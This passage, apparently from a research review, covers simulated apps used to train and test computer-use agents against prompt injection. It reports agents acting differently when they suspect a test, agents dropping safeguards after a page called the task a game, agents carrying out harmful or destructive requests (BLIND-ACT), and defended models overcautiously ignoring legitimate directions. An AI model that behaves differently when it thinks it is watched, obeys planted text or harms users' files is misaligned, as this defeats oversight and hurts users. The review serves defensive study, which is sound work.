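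If suspicion causes the safer behaviour, a simulation will underestimate the danger. Let w be the share of simulated runs in which the agent suspects a test. Using DeepSeek's rates, the simulation would measure an unsafe rate of

0.24w + 0.39(1 − w).

The expected measured rate would be 39% if the agent never suspected a test, 36% if it suspected a test in a fifth of runs, and 27% if it suspected a test in four fifths of runs.

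The comparison doesn't establish that suspicion made the models safer. The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and models might have refused them anyway. In one episode, a model recognised the simulation, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid for the test, and carried out the unsafe action. The researchers didn't find that suspicion affected outcomes systematically.

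BioShocking suggests that agents can also be less careful in a simulation than in real software. Its agents dropped their safeguards after a web page convinced them that they were in a game. An agent that treats a simulated mailbox as a game might forward a document that it would protect in a real one, so the test would overstate the risk. An agent is probably more careful if it thinks someone is grading its caution and less careful if it thinks its actions have no consequences.

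Agents can recognize a simulation from small details. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents protecting a simulated crew noticed that the clock started at zero and that people had placeholder names. They also found an attack labeled as test material and refused it, which is weak evidence that they would refuse a real attack. After the researchers replaced the timestamps and corrected the other clues, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation across 672 episodes. The researchers note that an agent could suspect it was in one without writing that down.

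The task itself can also reveal a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task. The researchers took ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and recreated them in the test environment. If a model suspects a test while doing this routine work, the environment is probably the cause. In an injection test, a crude instruction to ignore the user could make a model suspicious even in a perfect copy of a mailbox.

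*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to make tests more convincing. The first uses a filter that scores each simulated step for realism and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. The second continues real conversations with personal details removed, which brings the model's suspicion that it is being tested close to the level seen in ordinary use. The second method is harder to apply to computer-use agents, because researchers would also have to restore the applications to the state the user left them in.

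None of these four studies measured whether computer-use agents recognise simulated applications, but these applications are likely to contain the same kinds of clues. A copied shopping site may have an unfamiliar web address, and an invented mailbox may contain only a few messages, all from people with generic names.

Such clues could distort training more than testing. If every training page has the same artificial features, an agent can earn the full reward by resisting injected instructions only on pages with those features. It would then pass any test built the same way and fail only in real software.

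## Which safety questions can these environments help answer?

In a simulated application, a researcher can change one thing, keep everything else the same and rerun a task hundreds of times. This lets researchers test four claims that the training studies leave open.

| Claim to test | What varies | What stays fixed | What to measure | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance carries over to new software | Which apps, layouts, injection points or channels appear only in the test, one kind at a time | Model, amount of training, attacker's goals | Attack success and completion under attack, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions | Training on attacks helps about equally in both | It helps only in familiar conditions |
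| More training buys more resistance | Number of attacked examples, model size or training compute | Apps, training method, attacker's budget | Training needed to push attack success below a chosen limit | Attack success keeps falling, even for new attacks | It levels off above the limit |
| A particular element makes agents comply | That element, such as the sender's name | Everything the agent saw and did beforehand | Compliance over repeated runs | Compliance changes more than it does between unaltered replays | It changes no more than that |
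| Resistance lasts | Amount of ordinary training afterwards | Later training data, for agents with and without attack training | Gap between the two agents' attack success rates | The gap remains | The gap closes |

Three of the four experiments build on published suggestions. Ullrich and colleagues suggest using OpenApps to study generalisation across versions of an application. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target. *INFUSE* (2026), an injection benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, calls for controlled follow-up experiments because its data show only associations. The details of these three experiments, and the entire persistence experiment, are inferences from gaps in the evidence.

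### Training on some applications and testing on others

When DMAST's agent moved from MiniWoB++ to VisualWebArena, the websites, layouts and tasks all changed at once. ARLAS's test on AgentDojo also removed the browser. If an agent does badly in such a test, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible. A cleaner experiment would be to train an agent in a calendar and a messenger and test it in a shop. Another would be to keep the same applications but move the injections from messages to event descriptions.

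When building the training data for their guard, Cao and colleagues chose separately whether an injection appeared in the page's code, the screenshot or both, what kind of interface element carried it, and which of six types of goal it served. A researcher could therefore easily leave one channel out of training while keeping the same mix of goals.

The comparison also needs an agent with the same amount of training but no attacks. When Mou and colleagues tested unfamiliar attack wordings, most of the improvement came from ordinary practice. With A for the attack success rate, the share of the benefit that carries over is

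(A_clean-trained − A_attack-trained, in new apps) / (A_clean-trained − A_attack-trained, in familiar apps).

If training on attacks cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 10% in familiar applications but only from 30% to 25% in new ones, a quarter of the benefit has carried over to the new applications.

Some resistance to prompt injection learned outside agent tasks can carry over to them. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on short instruction-following examples, with no agent runs. On 123 agent tasks with injections in tool outputs, attacks succeeded in 4 cases, compared with 63 for the undefended model. It is unknown whether this resistance would extend to an agent that reads a screen.

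An agent could also appear to generalise by distrusting everything in an unfamiliar channel. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of distrust in models trained against injections. In one task, the original model fetched a verification code and changed the user's password as requested. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish without help. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training often penalises following directions in tool outputs and seldom rewards it.

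To fix this, they generated tasks that require following genuine directions, then trained the model to respond to an injected version of each task as it would to the clean one. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised completion under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Completion without attacks fell by one point, compared with seven for an earlier method that resisted attacks equally well. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do much better. The generalisation experiment should therefore put legitimate instructions in every channel that carries attacks.

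### How much training does resistance take?

Canale models the effort B needed to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target as

B(N) = aNᵅ,

where a and α are constants to be measured. In a reanalysis of public data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much defensive training (10^0.60 ≈ 4.0), or between 2.6 and 6.0 times by the 95% interval. The compute for ordinary pretraining grew faster, so by this measure defence became relatively cheaper with size.

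These classifiers don't operate software, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Canale proves that if total effort is the sum of several such curves, measurements on small models will underestimate the growth at larger sizes. Results from only 4B and 8B agents could therefore be too optimistic about larger ones.

Researchers could isolate the effect of attacked examples by training each agent on 10,000 runs, of which 0, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 contain an attack. The total stays fixed because adding attacked runs would also give the agent more practice at its tasks, which can reduce attack success by itself.

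Model size alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested 40 injected instructions in six wordings. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases against a 7B Qwen model, 42.5% against a compressed 14B Qwen model, and 27.1% against an 8B Llama model with similar accuracy on clean tasks. Tests of the effect of size should therefore compare models from the same family, trained with the same recipe.

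The result can also depend on the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) studied attempts to elicit harmful answers, not injections. Increasing model size from 0.5B to 7B parameters gave strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation, but little protection against those that need little. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) proposes reporting how attack success rises with the attacker's budget, rather than at a single budget. It also proposes starting automated attacks from random text, because one lucky start can decide the outcome. By this standard, a defence is strong if attack success rises only slightly as the budget grows.

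These environments can also test how the amount of reasoning an agent does during a task affects its vulnerability to prompt injection. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on their phone benchmark with its reasoning mode on and off. The attack success rate was 57.9% with reasoning and 51.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of complete attacks hardly changed (57 and 58), but partial attacks rose from 4 to 16 with reasoning. A larger experiment could test whether reasoning leads agents to start attacks they would otherwise not have reached because they gave up on the task.

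### What on the page makes an agent comply?

More attacks have succeeded through emails and direct messages than through some other channels, perhaps because agents trust the sender. To test this explanation, a researcher could branch a run and show the agent the same message under a colleague's name in one branch and a stranger's in the other.

Studies of other agents have already used this method. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one document from a search agent's results and reran everything after that point. *ReplayRCA* (2026) changed one action in a recorded run and added a placebo, in which the agent's original action was replayed and the agent continued afresh. The placebo matters because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. With Y = 1 if the agent complies and 0 otherwise, the effect of the sender's name is

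(average Y with the new name) − (average Y in unaltered replays).

The runs are better compared by their final state and the first sign of compliance, averaged over many continuations. Comparing them action by action would be misleading because runs can diverge quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options. One step later, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often in different parts of the website.

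A researcher needs about 350 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Lightweight applications make this many runs affordable, although the model's fees may then become the main cost. The runs should also cover many tasks, because a sender's name might affect compliance with a request to share a file but not with a request to click a link.

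### Does later training erode resistance?

Training a model to do more can weaken its earlier safety training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on harmless tasks, including web navigation, made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect in two small models trained on school mathematics problems, though it was smaller than the effect of training on harmful material.

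Both studies concern harmful requests from the user, so later training might affect resistance to injections differently. ARLAS and ToolHazard tested ordinary task training, but neither model had learned to resist attacks beforehand, so the results don't show whether it does.

To test whether resistance to prompt injection lasts through later training, a researcher could take two copies of an agent, train only one against attacks, and then train both on the same harmless tasks. Testing both at several points would show whether the gap between them closes. These tests should measure how often each agent attempts what an attack tells it to do, because an agent that becomes better at using software will also finish more of the attacks it starts. A third copy, also trained against attacks, could practise on a few attacked tasks during the later training to test whether that is enough to preserve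 its resistance.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used controls that prompt-injection studies could adopt. It measured how much refusals eroded on 420 harmful prompts, checked for false refusals on 350 harmless ones, and repeated the training five times with different samples of data. The injection studies that rely on a single training run can't distinguish a repeatable effect from chance.

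### Harm without an attacker

The same environments can test whether agents cause harm while doing what the user asked. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on the OSWorld desktop that measures "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. OS-BLIND also tests agents on harmless requests that have harmful outcomes.

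BLIND-ACT has 90 tasks, split evenly among three kinds. Some require attention to context, as when a user asks the agent to share meeting notes that turn out to contain private remarks. Others are ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the agent finds two scripts and may delete every file if it guesses from their names. The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them.

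Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, agents showed blind goal-directedness in an average of 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B showed it in 84.4% of tasks but completed the undesired action in only 21.1%, another case where an agent appeared safer because it was less capable. A prompt telling agents to stop and reflect before each step reduced the average rate of blind goal-directedness to 61.4%.

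Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. A model judge scored the runs. Its labels matched human labels 93.75% of the time, but that check covered 48 runs by a single model.

In BLIND-ACT, the problem lies in the user's request rather than in injected text, and the agent should question the request, ask for details or stop. Some agents recognised a danger and went ahead because the user had asked. Training against injections often rewards an agent for keeping to the user's task whatever the page contains, so it might make blind goal-directedness worse. Running BLIND-ACT before and after such training would test this. Shayegani and colleagues propose adversarial training on tasks like those in BLIND-ACT, and ask whether correcting the single step where an agent goes wrong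 would work as well as training on whole runs.

Ordinary disruptions are a separate risk. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds nine of them to the 369 OSWorld tasks, including pop-ups, accidental clicks, lost network connections and login checks. Despite the benchmark's name, no attacker is trying to give the agent a different goal, so the benchmark measures only whether the agent finishes the user's task.

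UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.2% of tasks without disruptions. The paper's average of 18.7% includes this result, and the average across the nine disruptions alone is 18.1%. Pop-ups, login checks and changes of screen resolution each cut the success rate to between 10% and 12%, while most of the other disruptions had little effect.

Sun and colleagues then trained the agent in disrupted environments and added a second model, which summarised changes on the screen and checked for faults before the task began. The success rate rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% with altered resolution. The 128 training tasks came from the benchmark itself, so the gains may partly reflect the agent's familiarity with it.

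A pop-up from AgentHijack would make a good control for an injection experiment. A researcher could show the same window in the same place, once with a neutral notice and once with a planted instruction. If the agent fails equally often with both, the window is distracting it, and the instruction may have had no effect.

### Shared environments and comparable results

Few groups can build all these environments themselves. *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025) announced the launch of OpenEnv, a common interface for agent environments from Meta and Hugging Face. Any compliant environment accepts the same basic commands to reset it, take a step and read its state, so a training program written for one can run the others. As of June 2026, a committee that includes Meta's PyTorch team, Nvidia and Hugging Face coordinates the project. Hugging Face's documentation, *OpenEnv*,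 still describes the project as experimental.

OpenEnv also hosts environments for risks that don't involve an attacker. In a calendar environment with access permissions and scheduling constraints, the success rate fell from about 90% on explicit tasks to about 40% on ambiguous ones, according to the *OpenEnv* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

Hugging Face lists four applications in the OpenApps package for OpenEnv (calendar, to-do list, messenger and maps), so injection researchers can hold back few for testing. The package's click command takes an element's identifier, not screen coordinates, so an agent that works only from screenshots would need an adapter.

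A common interface doesn't by itself make results comparable. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and leaves scoring to other software, so two groups could run the same simulated messenger and count different things as a successful attack. The project plans to add shared sets of tasks and automatic checks of environment quality, which would make results easier to compare.

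The problems in the published results suggest four further requirements:

- **Hidden test applications.** Developers can't train on applications they have never seen. An independent host would have to replace them regularly, because testing a commercial model sends its developer the screens.
- **Common attackers.** Two agents' attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same skill, information and number of attempts.
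- **Full run records.** These should include every observation, action and change of state, along with the prompts and safeguards in use. Other researchers could then rescore the runs by their own definition of success.
- **Error bars.** They should cover variation between tasks, versions of the application and repeated training runs, as well as between attempts.

### Should researchers release their attackers?

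Shared attackers are the hardest of these to provide, because anyone could also use them against real products. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private for this reason.

The argument for release is that outsiders can't otherwise check a developer's claims, and that published lists of attacks soon stop working. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attackers on software-project tasks from AgentDyn. The attackers also succeeded on AgentDyn's shopping and daily-life tasks, including against models they hadn't been trained against. They succeeded on AgentDojo too, where a fixed attack failed completely.

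The same result is also a reason not to release a trained attacker, because one that works on unfamiliar tasks and models is useful to criminals as well as testers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, so a company that fixed its own agent before the release would still leave users of other agents exposed. A developer also can't recall model weights once people have copied them. Even a benchmark without a trained attacker carries some of this risk, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their task designs could show criminals which channels mislead agents. Shayegani and colleagues are releasing BLIND-ACT with a content warning and a use agreement, though people can ignore both.

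Withholding attacker models offers limited protection because published papers already explain how to train them. It mainly stops people who lack the skill or money to train their own. Withholding the strongest models protects more, since few outsiders could afford training on the scale of GPT-Red's.

One compromise that follows from these arguments is to host the attacker as a service, though none of these sources proposes it. Developers would submit an agent, the service would attack it only inside simulated applications, and the scores would be public. Full run records would reveal the attacks, so the host would have to share them only with vetted researchers and publish versions with the planted text removed. Researchers could still release weaker attackers openly, for work on small models that nobody uses to handle real accounts.
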